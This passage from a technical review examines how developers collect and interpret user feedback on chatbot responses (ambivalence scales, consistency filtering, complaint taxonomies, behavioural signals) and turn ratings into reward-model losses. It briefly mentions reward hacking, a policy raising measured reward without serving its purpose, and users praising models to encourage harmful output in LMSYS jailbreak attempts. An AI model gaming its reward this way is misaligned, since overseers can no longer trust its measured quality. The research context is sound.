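The researchers also tested whether the ambivalence score helped a statistical model predict a picture's food group. With the bipolar rating alone, the model identified none of the carbohydrates and 47% of the sweets. Adding the ambivalence score raised these figures to 35% and 73%. Fruit improved from 68% to 74%, while meat fell from 90% to 84% because its low bipolar rating had already set it apart. The test used each picture's average ratings and treated its food group as the correct answer. The results are good evidence that the separate questions add information, but they do not show how accurately a developer could identify one user's mixed evaluation of one response.

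### The dispute over separate scales

Using two scales makes sense only if people can feel positive and negative at once. The *bipolar* view is that they cannot, because positive and negative feeling are opposite directions on one line. Souders and Yu, who favour separate scales, acknowledge that the question has been unresolved for more than 60 years.

James Russell and James Carroll defended the bipolar view in *On the Bipolarity of Positive and Negative Affect* (1999). Other psychologists had found only weak negative correlations between people's positive and negative ratings and concluded that the two were largely independent. Russell and Carroll replied that the bipolar view, properly worked out, also predicts weak correlations.

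Part of their case is that "enthusiastic" and "nervous" are not opposites, since both describe an excited state, so a low correlation between them proves little. The period a question covers also matters, because someone can be happy on Monday and sad on Tuesday, and will report both if asked about the week. Random error in the answers weakens correlations further.

Their most important point is about the zero on a one-sided scale. Suppose everyone's feeling, x, lies on a single line, with a normal distribution centred on zero. A person at +3 reports 3 for positive and 0 for negative, and a person at −3 reports the reverse. Everyone on the negative half of the line gives the same positive rating, 0, however unhappy they are. If the distribution has a standard deviation of 1, each scale has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. At least one of the two ratings is always zero, so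 their product is always zero and their covariance is −(0.40 × 0.40), or about −0.16. The correlation is −0.16/0.34, or about −0.47. A researcher who expected perfect opposites to correlate at −1 would therefore wrongly reject the bipolar view.

On this account, only people who score high on both scales at the same moment count as evidence. The two-question procedure does find such people, but a defender of the bipolar view could say that the procedure itself produces their high scores. A user who has to ignore every fault must imagine how good the response would have been without them. Two 4s could then be hypothetical judgements from someone whose actual feeling was neutral.

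Some users might also treat the negative scale as the positive scale reversed. An indifferent person, who would mark the middle of a single scale, would then answer 50 out of 100 on both, and the formula would give them a high ambivalence score of 50. If everyone had answered the picture questions this way, the positive and negative ratings would add up to 100. The averages add up to 103 for fruit, 104 for carbohydrates and only 114 even for sweets, which gives some reason for concern. Averages can't show how each person used the sliders, but a developer should label 0 clearly as "not at all bad" and try the questions on a dull, faultless response. Users who give it two middling ratings have misunderstood the scales.

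Direct evidence also supports separability. Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo found that people who had just seen the bittersweet film *Life Is Beautiful* were more likely to report feeling both happy and sad than people about to see it. Defenders of the bipolar view reply that people may switch quickly between the two feelings and report both, which a single questionnaire cannot easily rule out.

A correlation cited in the robot study is harder to reconcile with the bipolar view. In a survey of 1,146 people in Japan and Europe, general positive and general negative attitudes to robots had a correlation of +0.21. If the two were opposite halves of one scale, the correlation could not be positive, whatever the distribution. But some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which would raise the correlation. The two sets of statements may also have covered different aspects of robots.

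Souders and Yu point to a similar possibility in job satisfaction. Frederick Herzberg's two-factor theory holds that poor pay or insecurity makes workers dissatisfied, but good pay does little to satisfy them. Satisfaction comes from responsibility and recognition instead. Users might treat a chatbot's correctness the way workers treat pay, complaining when it is missing and taking it for granted when it is there. If so, a positive rating would mostly reflect other aspects, and a developer would need the negative rating to learn about errors. None of these studies tested this on AI responses.

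For someone collecting ratings, the dispute matters most when the user gives only two overall ratings. A developer can avoid it by asking users who give a high negative rating what was wrong. If a user replies that December is missing, they have reported a fault, whichever theory of feeling is right.

Another check would be to leave out the instruction to ignore one side. Weng and DeMarree measured ambivalence without it by asking people how well each of six words described their attitude. Three words were positive, such as "favorable", and three were negative, such as "unfavorable". If users still give high ratings to both positive and negative words, the instruction cannot be the cause.

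### Asking the same question again

Even a careful pair of ratings might come out differently the next day, so researchers check by having the same person rate the same thing twice. An early example from language-model training is a machine translation study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, which compared five-point ratings with choices between two translations. Raters agreed with themselves, and with one another, about equally well in both formats. Reliability was best for five-point ratings after the researchers adjusted for each rater's habits, such as marking everything harshly. This adjustment makes raters more comparable, but it does not help with a translation that is fluent in one half and wrong in the other.

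Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an International Conference on Machine Learning paper, that developers should check whether a rating reflects a real preference before training on it. They sort ratings into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. A *constructed preference* is an opinion formed on the spot from whatever is on the person's mind, so it can change with the wording or the occasion. A *measurement artifact* comes from a misunderstanding or a failure to read. A *genuine preference* is a real attitude, although it may not be fully settled.

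They propose four tests of consistency to tell these apart:

- *Over time*: does the person give the same item a similar rating on another occasion?
- *Across wordings*: does the rating survive a change of phrasing that leaves the meaning alone?
- *Across orders*: does it depend on which item came first?
- *Across items*: does the person take a similar position on related items?

The researchers applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset of ratings of conversations with language models. They found 136 cases where one person's scores for responses to nearly identical prompts differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The response was also the same in only 65 of these. In the other 71, the person had mostly rated different answers to the same prompt, and so had good reason to change the score. When the researchers also required the responses to come from the same model, 44 cases remained.

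Of the 44 inconsistent cases, 25 were classified as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Because these proportions cover only inconsistent ratings, they don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

The constructed preferences matter most here. The researchers typically used this category when a response had both strengths and weaknesses or when two reasonable standards conflicted. In one case, a person asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings, received advice on writing a cookbook, and rated it 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. They may have formed a new opinion each time, or they may have thought throughout that the advice was useful but was not a story, and weighed those two opinions differently. The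 researchers chose the category by reading the content, without questioning the raters, and they acknowledge that different states of mind can produce the same pattern of scores.

### The 18.6% figure

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which annotators rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to give a model each prompt. They were not users rating answers to their own questions.

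Ghafouri and colleagues measured the inconsistency behind this figure without using repeated ratings. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. But prompts within a theme can differ greatly. If an annotator rates a harmless privacy question 5 and a dangerous one 95, this measure counts the difference toward inconsistency, even though the ratings differ because the annotator can tell the two questions apart.

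To test the effect of filtering, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 reversals would be about 11%. The paper does not explain how the published figure was calculated, but it may combine both counts, which total 28 prompts, or just under 19%. If it does, filtering out inconsistent annotators accounts for only about 11 of those 19 percentage points.

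The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by roughly half that amount, although the abstract presents the full difference as the shift that filtering produces.

Even the smaller figures show that the choice of annotators affects the result, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

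### What a consistency filter removes

The advice to exclude inconsistent ratings or give them less weight is sensible when the ratings are careless, but a mixed evaluation can also produce inconsistent ratings. The spreadsheet user's opinion may stay the same, at 4 for approval and 4 for disapproval, while their rating switches between thumbs up and thumbs down depending on which side comes to mind first.

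Psychological research gives this some support. Schneider and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people spent two minutes moving a cursor towards or away from a target to show their moment-by-moment feelings about a person. Those with mixed feelings changed position more often, and the changes did not die down. In Schneider and colleagues' own three studies, students labelled words or pictures "positive" or "negative" by moving a mouse to one of two buttons. When they had mixed views about the subject, such as abortion or chocolate, the mouse's path bent further towards the button they did not choose. None of these experiments involved chatbot ratings, so how often users with mixed evaluations change their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings remains unknown.

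To calculate the possible damage, take the earlier example of 10,000 responses, of which users liked 6,000, had mixed views about 2,500 and disliked 1,500. Suppose each user rates the response twice. Users who liked a response press thumbs-up 95% of the time, those who disliked it press thumbs-down 95% of the time, and those with mixed views are equally likely to press either. The probability of giving the same rating twice is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, for a user with a clear opinion and 50% for a user with a mixed evaluation.

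If the developer keeps only the responses with two matching thumbs, that leaves 5,430 liked responses, about 1,358 disliked ones and 1,250 mixed ones. This removes about 1,960 responses, nearly two-thirds of them mixed, and lowers the share of mixed evaluations from 25% to under 16%. The mixed evaluations that remain are harder to find, because each has two thumbs up or two thumbs down and looks like a firm opinion.

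Some users will always resolve the conflict the same way. If the spreadsheet user always values correctness over tone, they will press thumbs-down every time, and a consistency check will classify this as a reliable dislike. Repeated thumbs ratings therefore can't identify mixed evaluations, whether the developer keeps or discards the inconsistent cases.

Asking the separate positive and negative questions twice works better. Suppose the spreadsheet user gives 4 for positive and 3 for negative on one day, and 3 and 4 on another. The thumb would probably change from up to down, but each rating has moved by only one point, and the ambivalence formula gives 2.5 both times. A developer who checks the two ratings for consistency, instead of the thumb, would keep this user. For responses with both strengths and weaknesses, Ghafouri and colleagues' own guidelines similarly recommend collecting separate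 ratings of specific qualities and accepting that some items will vary.

Repeated questions are harder to use with ordinary users than with paid annotators. The guidelines call for at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Google's coding assistant received only about one rating for every two users in nine weeks. A developer would have to recruit a panel, because it could not calculate a consistency score for every user who rates a response.

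Users also learn about a response by using it. If the spreadsheet user discovers the missing December and gives the answer a lower rating when asked again after two weeks, the new rating is better informed and should not count against the user's reliability. The developer has to repeat the question before the user learns anything new, or ask what has changed.

Careless users can also appear ambivalent. Someone who selects 5 on every scale to get through the form receives the highest possible ambivalence score, 5, and will receive it again when the questions are repeated. A response with an obvious failure and no merits can expose this, since nobody who had read it would rate it 5 on the positive scale.

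Rating speed also does not reliably show whether a user's evaluation is mixed. Participants in Schneider and colleagues' study took about 1.5 seconds to respond to words they had mixed views about and 1.3 seconds for the others. But in a later study cited by the TUNA researchers, people responded faster to things they were ambivalent about than to neutral ones. A slow click could therefore come from a user with mixed views or from one with no opinion.

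The table shows the pattern to expect from each kind of user if a developer asks both questions on scales from 0 to 5, then asks them again before the user has learned anything new. Here, a rating is unstable if the user has no settled views on either side and makes it up from scratch each time.

| Evaluation | First pair of ratings | Second pair of ratings | Repeated thumbs | Answer about feeling torn |
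|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Both high, such as 4 and 4 | Both still high | May change, or may always follow the side that counts for more | Often yes, but a user can see both sides without feeling torn |
| Indifferent | Both low, such as 1 and 1 | Both still low | May change for trivial reasons | Usually no |
| Unstable | Almost any pair, such as 4 and 1 | Very different, such as 1 and 4 | Often change | Varies with the occasion |
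| Careless | Unrelated to the response | Either random or the same for every response | Either random or always the same button | Unrelated to the other answers |

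## Detecting mixed evaluations in comments, follow-up messages and behaviour

Few users will answer extra questions about a response, but many keep talking to the chatbot, and their next message often contains an opinion of the last answer. Researchers call such unprompted praise, complaints and corrections *naturally occurring feedback*. One sentence can express both sides of a mixed evaluation, so a developer who reads it carefully may not need a second rating scale.

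### A worked example

Suppose the chatbot corrects the yearly total in a spreadsheet but swaps the day and month in every date. The user writes, "Great, that fixed the totals, but the dates are wrong."

A developer can process this message in four steps, using a language model or a human annotator:

1. Copy out each span of text that evaluates the response, and leave out new requests.
2. Label each span as positive or negative, and record the aspect and the part of the response it concerns.
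3. Set aside words that may only be polite.
4. Flag the response if the remaining spans include both praise and criticism, or if the text contradicts the button the user pressed.

| Words | Polarity | Aspect | Part of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great" | Positive, or only polite | None named | None named |
| "that fixed the totals" | Positive | Correctness | Formula for the yearly total |
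| "the dates are wrong" | Negative | Correctness | Date column |

Both clear spans are about correctness, so if the developer recorded only aspects, the user would seem to have called the answer both correct and incorrect. The last column resolves this apparent contradiction.

The thumbs rating matters when the text contains only praise or only criticism. A thumbs-up with the comment "the dates are wrong" probably means that the user liked the answer apart from the dates, although they may have pressed the wrong button. A thumbs-down with the same comment isn't flagged as mixed, even if the user liked the totals but didn't mention them. The procedure can therefore find mixed evaluations but can't rule them out.

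The word "great" is the most likely to mislead a detector. If the user had written "Great, thanks, but the dates are wrong", the message would contain a complaint and some polite wording, but a detector that counts thanks as approval would report a mixed evaluation. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a system that estimates user satisfaction in task-oriented conversations. An assistant tells a user that the requested dates are unavailable and offers to check others. The user declines and says thank you. The system classifies the user as satisfied, mainly because of the "Thank you". The thanks are poor evidence of satisfaction, though the user may have been satisfied with the service.

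One remedy is to count a positive span only if it names something the response did. Bare thanks can have their own category, much as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, made "polite greeting" one of 11 intentions behind users' messages. This rule would also set aside sincere thanks from people who liked everything, but that matters little in a search for mixed evaluations, because a bare "thanks" doesn't show what was good.

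### Four kinds of complaint and one kind of praise

Both *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* use a taxonomy that Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues proposed in 2024. It has four negative categories and one positive:

- *Repeat or rephrase*: the user asks again because the response missed the point.
- *Make aware with correction*: the user points out an error and supplies the right information.
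- *Make aware without correction*: the user objects but does not supply the answer.
- *Ask for clarification*: the user doubts the response or asks for something it left out.
- *Positive feedback*: the user praises the response, thanks the chatbot or confirms that the answer worked.

"The dates are wrong" belongs in the third category. The categories describe how the user reacts to a problem, so a developer would still have to record the aspect and the part separately.

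Neither study allows a positive and a negative label on the same message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a New York University team found five messages that fitted more than one category. One of them praised the answer and then asked the chatbot to continue from step 17. The team gave each message a single label, using an order of priority that covers only the four negative categories. In the appendix, they state that positive and negative labels never overlap, although they describe this message as containing both.

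*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a paper from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, IBM and MIT, describes its method as extracting spans, but its prompt tells a language model to assign one category to a whole user message. The method then discards all the positive messages, because its focus is on fixing faults. If the model labels the spreadsheet user's message positive, the complaint about the dates is discarded with it, while a negative label keeps the complaint but loses the praise for the totals.

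### The WildFeedback labels

An earlier project, *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), allowed a message to have both satisfaction and dissatisfaction labels. It used GPT-4o to label messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The nine satisfaction labels include praise, gratitude and acknowledgement, and the nine dissatisfaction labels include factual error, insufficient detail and style. The project adapted these labels from a method that had derived its criteria from conversations with thumbs ratings. The prompt includes an instruction to list every label that applies from both lists.

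One satisfaction label, "Getting There", is for a user who thinks a response has merit or is improving but is not fully satisfied. According to the instructions, a dissatisfaction label may also be needed, so the spreadsheet user's message could receive both "Getting There" and "Factual Error".

When expert annotators applied the labels to a sample, "Getting There" made up 18% of the satisfaction labels, behind only praise (30%) and gratitude (20%). This suggests that partial approval is more common than five messages in 443 implies, but the two figures have different denominators, and "Getting There" also covers users who say only that an answer is better than the last one.

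The labels also give more detail about faults than about merits, because factual error, insufficient detail and style each identify an aspect of the response, while praise and gratitude do not. A developer would learn that the user had found a factual error and was otherwise fairly pleased, but not that the totals had pleased them.

Shi and colleagues studied 148,715 conversations with more than one turn and found satisfaction in 5,447 and dissatisfaction in 13,582. They report that about 12.8% contained any feedback, which matches the sum of the two counts. That sum counts a conversation twice if it contains both. The number with both would be the most useful figure for studying mixed evaluations, but it can't be calculated from these totals.

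The satisfaction datasets that Kim and colleagues used make the two sides of a mixed evaluation harder to separate, because each message has a single rating from 1 to 5. An average of 3 is labelled "neutral", which they define as a response that partly fulfilled the request. Between 27% and 32% of the labelled messages are neutral. Like the middle star, this label can mean either a mixed evaluation or indifference.

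### How many mixed messages a detector finds

To test GPT-4o's labels, Shi and colleagues had four experts annotate 50 conversations. At least two experts annotated each conversation, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The table includes *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement between two sets of labels that is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

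| Measure | Satisfaction | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Precision (share of the model's positive detections that were right) | 73.2% | 83.3% |
| Recall (share of the true cases that the model found) | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| Kappa, model and experts | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Kappa, between experts | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The accuracy figures make the detector seem better than it is. Based on the other figures, about 30% of the messages in the sample expressed dissatisfaction, so a detector that never reported dissatisfaction would have been right about 70% of the time. GPT-4o missed more than half of the messages that expressed dissatisfaction.

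To detect a mixed evaluation, the model has to find both satisfaction and dissatisfaction. If it finds satisfaction 73.6% of the time and dissatisfaction 48.4% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will find both in 0.736 × 0.484, or about 36%, of mixed messages. Of 100 such messages, it would label about 38 as purely satisfied, 13 as purely dissatisfied and 13 as neither. A newer model may do better, but the experts agreed only moderately about dissatisfaction, which limits how accurately anyone can measure the improvement.

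The New York team had similar trouble with GPT-4o-mini. When they tested it on whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out did contain some. The team found feedback in the second message of 30 out of 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, while Shi and colleagues found it in at most 12.8% of their WildChat conversations. Part of the gap must come from missed cases, but the definitions also differ. The New York team counted requests for clarification as negative feedback, even though a user who asks "Does that include weekends?" may have no complaint.

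A written comment, like a heart reaction, may concern something other than the last response. The New York team assumed that feedback always concerned the latest response, but acknowledged that users sometimes want to revise an earlier one. For example, "The dates are wrong" could describe a fault that was already in the first version of the spreadsheet, so the developer should compare both versions before applying the complaint to the second.

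### The dispute over whether the feedback helps

Finding a complaint is worthwhile only if it helps to improve responses. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports mixed results. The team had GPT-4o-mini replace responses that had drawn complaints, using either the original request alone or the request together with the old response and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of replacements and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. Higher scores are better.

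| Source of complaints, and model | MT-Bench without complaint | MT-Bench with complaint | WildBench without complaint | WildBench with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below the 26.0 it had scored before training. Mistral improved greatly from −19.0 either way, but more without the complaints. The team suggest that WildBench requests are already clear and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

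They also found that in the LMSYS conversations, which come from a site where people compare models, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make a model produce harmful content. Users praised the model to encourage it. A detector could label such praise correctly and still give the developer a poor guide to what the model should do.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* argues that complaints are more useful than such results suggest. In its experiment, two models each revised 1,000 responses that real users had complained about, once with the complaint and once without it. Another model then judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint. Including the complaint raised the resolution rate from 70% to 89% for the large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the small one, Qwen3-8B.

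The exact rates of 89% and 53% deserve little confidence because they depend on a judge that often disagreed with people. Annotators checked 65 of the real cases, and the kappa between them and the judge was only 0.24, excluding two cases on unfamiliar topics. The judge was also shown the user's complaint, so it measured whether the revision did what the user had asked, and users can be mistaken. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot properly verify the correction when a user objects without giving the right answer, as with "the dates are wrong".

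The direction of the effect is more credible because it also appeared where the judge was reliable. The team inserted errors into good responses, for instance by reversing a condition in code, and generated complaints about them. In this test, the judge's kappa was 0.81, and the large model's resolution rate rose from 86% to 96% when it had a complaint that explained the fix.

The small model also fixed more of the inserted errors when the complaint was more detailed. It fixed 49% without help and about 60% when told only that something was wrong, which is roughly the information in a thumbs-down. It fixed 66% when the complaint described the problem, as a comment like "The dates are wrong" roughly does, and 81% when the complaint explained the fix.

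### Why a judge can miss the improvement

Developers often use a language model as a judge to choose the better of two responses. The team looked at cases where only the revision made with the complaint had resolved it, so the judge should have chosen that revision. On real conversations, it did so in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The team selected those cases using the weak resolution labels, so some apparent mistakes may have been sound choices. But with the inserted errors, where the labels were better, the judge still chose the fixed response only 55% of the time for the large model, against 81% for the small one.

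The researchers attribute this to a model's difficulty in recognising errors it could not have fixed itself. To test this, they had the large model judge pairs of revisions written by the small one. It picked the right revision in 88% of cases where it could fix the error unaided, and in 72% of cases where it had needed the complaint. Revisions made without a complaint also contained more style changes, which the large model seems to have favoured.

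This may explain part of the New York team's result, since they also relied on automatic scoring. When a reward model compared their two kinds of replacement on LMSYS, it scored the one written with the complaint higher in only 19% of cases. That rose to 48% when the reward model was given the complaint, which is still no better than a tie. This is less likely to explain the WildBench result, because those questions came from other conversations and no complaint was hidden from the judge.

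Both teams could be right, because they tested different things. A complaint can help a model repair the response in question, but training on many repairs might teach habits that don't suit other requests. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* covers only the repair of individual responses. The researchers did no training, though they expect the benefit to carry over to it.

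They also left out many of the complaints that matter for mixed evaluations. Before the experiment, a model removed feedback that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan, and kept 48% of the feedback. The model was instructed to treat complaints about tone and length as subjective, so feedback from a user who found an answer correct but tiresome would usually have been removed. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these decisions, which supports the sorting, but the removed complaints may still have mattered to the users who wrote them.

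### Predicting satisfaction from separate aspects

Some conversations contain no comment evaluating the responses. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how satisfied a user would be with an IT-help conversation by first judging it on separate aspects. They wrote eight questions on matters such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality, plus one on overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. For each question, GPT-3.5 assigned a probability to every possible score. A small neural network then combined these probabilities to predict a particular human judge's ratings.

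The network was trained on 741 ratings of synthetic conversations and tested on 223 ratings of real conversations that the judges had just had themselves. Asking GPT-3.5 directly about overall satisfaction gave a typical error of 0.90 points, worse than the 0.82 from guessing the average score every time. Using all nine questions and the network reduced the error to 0.42.

The network does less well when measured by correlation. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the real ratings, up from 0.14 for the direct question. On the synthetic conversations, the error and the correlation are hard to reconcile. The constant guess was again off by 0.82 and the network by 0.40, while the correlation was 0.40. If all three figures came from the same pool of ratings, a correlation of 0.40 would mean an error of at least about 0.75. Hashemi and colleagues may have calculated the correlation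 differently, for instance within each judge's ratings. Until that is clear, it is safer not to rely on their conclusion that the method explains about three-quarters of the variation in ratings.

When the network received the judge's own answers to the eight questions, the correlation rose to 0.72, so people's overall ratings were fairly predictable from their opinions of individual qualities. The weak point was GPT-3.5's ability to guess those opinions. Its direct scores for redundancy, conciseness and efficiency had almost no correlation with the judges' scores, and a user might well criticise an otherwise good answer on these points.

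Removing the settings specific to each judge lowered the correlation more than any other change tested, from 0.35 to 0.20. One person may forgive a long answer with good citations while another marks it down, so the same merits and faults lead to different totals. Most chatbot users give too few ratings for a developer to learn how each of them weighs these qualities. For finding mixed evaluations, the eight separate scores are more useful than the predicted total, because a high score for citations and a low one for conciseness suggest what the user may have liked and disliked. The scores are still a model's guess about the user until someone asks the user directly.

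### Regenerating, copying, editing and leaving

Users also act on responses without commenting on them. Developers can record these actions from far more people than write comments, but each action could reflect approval, disapproval or both.

A user who regenerates a response may still like some or all of it. The spreadsheet user might press the button to get December included while hoping to keep the layout, and someone naming a cat might press it because the first list was fun. OpenAI asked ChatGPT users to compare the old and new responses, which would have been unnecessary if the click reliably showed rejection. Written requests for changes are ambiguous in the same way. They made up half of the dissatisfaction labels that annotators gave in *WildFeedback*, under the heading "Revision", but the user who wants the pasta recipe to be vegan may have no objection to the cooking instructions.

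Copying suggests that the user found something worth keeping, especially if they copied only part of the response. They might also have wanted to check a formula elsewhere or show a colleague a mistake. The log looks the same in each case unless the user explains in a later message.

*Editing* is the most informative of the four. If the user changes the range in one formula and keeps everything else, the edit shows which part they objected to, and the unchanged text is a reasonable sign of what they accepted. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* cites earlier work that learned users' preferences from such edits. But people also edit good text to add a name or suit a particular reader, and they leave in errors they haven't noticed. Users make many edits after pasting the answer into another program, where the chatbot's developer can't see them.

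*Leaving* is the hardest reaction to interpret. Most WildChat conversations consist of a single turn, so users usually write nothing more after a response. They may leave because they are satisfied or because they have given up. *WildFeedback* has a satisfaction label for ending on a positive note and a dissatisfaction label for not answering the chatbot's questions, but both require a message to label.

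Conversation length is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that satisfaction fell as coding conversations grew longer and users spent more of their time correcting errors, but a user may also stay for 20 messages because the help is good. Length and the other signals are better used to choose which users to ask for feedback. For example, someone who copies half of an answer and then regenerates it probably liked some of it and disliked some of it, and two short questions at that moment could establish whether they did.

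## Turning thumbs and stars into a training objective

Researchers were training chatbots on users' ratings well before ChatGPT. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the University of Montreal's entry for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition to build a chatbot that could make small talk through the company's Echo speakers. The system had 22 components that could each propose a reply, and a scoring model usually chose among them. When a conversation ended, the system prompted the user for a score from 1 to 5.

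The team first trained the scoring model on crowdworkers' labels, from "very poor" to "excellent", which they converted by hand to the numbers 1 to 5. They did not know whether these numbers matched what Alexa users thought, so they also fitted a linear reward model to the users' own scores. This reward model used 23 features, including the length of the reply, the number of turns so far and the sentiment of the user's last message. The team labelled every reply with the conversation's final score, so a good reply in a low-scoring conversation got a low label.

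Serban and colleagues had 4,340 scored conversations and kept 1,085 for testing. On these, the model's mean squared error was 0.96, against 0.99 for always guessing the average, so it explained about 3% of the variation in scores. The rank correlation between its predictions and users' scores was 0.19. The researchers blamed the small dataset and the scores themselves, since one misunderstanding at the end could produce a low score after an otherwise excellent conversation.

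In another version, they used the user's next message to identify which replies were at fault. A reply that drew a negative message received a reward of zero, and each of the others received the final score divided by the number of turns. In a ten-turn conversation with a score of 4 and one negative message, the reply that drew it would get 0 and the other nine would get 0.4 each.

The team trained only on conversations with scores and acknowledged that this introduced "a significant bias". They thought the users who left without scoring had probably found the system very poor or lacking a feature they expected.

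### Four routes from a rating to an update

Developers can now choose between four main ways of using such ratings.

| Route | What each training example contains | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on stars | A prompt, a response and a number | A reward model |
| Classifier of thumbs | A prompt, a response and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A reward model |
| Pairs | A prompt, a liked response and a disliked one | A reward model, or the policy directly |
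| Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) | A prompt, a response and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The policy directly |

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of these methods, notes that developers can reuse a separate reward model across tasks. But the model can overfit its data or encourage *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the measured reward without serving the purpose behind it. Training the policy directly is simpler and usually more stable, but leaves no reward model to reuse.

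In the formulas below, x is the prompt with any earlier conversation, y is the response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Training adjusts the model to minimize the *loss*.

To compare the routes, suppose 20 people ask for the household budget and all receive the answer that leaves out December. Each has the same mixed evaluation of it, but ten press thumbs-up and ten press thumbs-down.

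### Regression on stars

If s is the number of stars, the usual loss is the average of

(s − r(x, y))²

Suppose the ten satisfied clicks had been five-star ratings and the other ten had been one-star ratings. The squared error would be smallest when r equals their average, 3. Twenty ratings of three stars would produce the same reward. With squared error, going from one star to two also counts as the same improvement as going from four to five.

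A 2026 successor drops that assumption during training. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, use *ordinal regression*, which needs only the order of the ratings. For K possible ratings, the model estimates the probability that s is above each level k from 1 to K − 1:

loss = −Σₖ [I(s > k) log P(s > k) + (1 − I(s > k)) log(1 − P(s > k))]

reward = 1 + Σₖ P(s > k)

Here I(s > k) is 1 if the rating is above level k and 0 otherwise. Peng and colleagues used four satisfaction levels that a language model had inferred from users' follow-up messages in WildChat, but the same loss works for stars.

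On their scale, ten 4s and ten 1s would make all three probabilities 0.5, for a reward of 2.5. Ten 3s and ten 2s would make the probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0, for the same reward. The separate probabilities distinguish the two cases, but adding them up loses that distinction. It also brings back the equal spacing that the training loss avoided, because moving up any one level adds 1 to the reward.

The method can produce a useful reward model. Peng and colleagues' larger model (8 billion parameters) scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks factually correct answers despite distractions of style and length. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. But on RewardBench, a more general test, seven of the eight scored higher than Peng and colleagues' model.

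### A classifier of thumbs

A classifier estimates the probability p = σ(r(x, y)) that a rating will be a thumbs-up. If u is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, its *cross-entropy* loss is

−[u log p + (1 − u) log(1 − p)]

Meta's reward model for hearts is of this kind, with a missing heart treated as a thumbs-down. For the spreadsheet answer, the 20 losses add up to −10 log p − 10 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5. If the classifier starts at 0.8, the ten thumbs down pull the estimate down with a strength of 10/0.2 = 50, while the ten thumbs up push it up with a strength of 10/0.8 = 12.5, so the estimate falls until the two are equal. A real reward model shares its parameters across millions of responses, so its estimate may settle above or below 0.5.

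The effect of a 0.5 estimate on the policy depends on how the policy's other answers to the same question score. Training will make the spreadsheet answer less likely if they score 0.8 and more likely if they score 0.3.

### Pairs of liked and disliked responses

The third route uses the *Bradley-Terry* model, which predicts the result of a comparison from the difference between two scores. If y₁ is the response the user liked and y₂ the one they disliked, the loss is

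−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Both responses in a comparison have to answer the same prompt. Most users ask a question once and rate at most one answer, so a developer who starts from thumbs ratings has to find users who asked nearly the same question or use regenerated answers.

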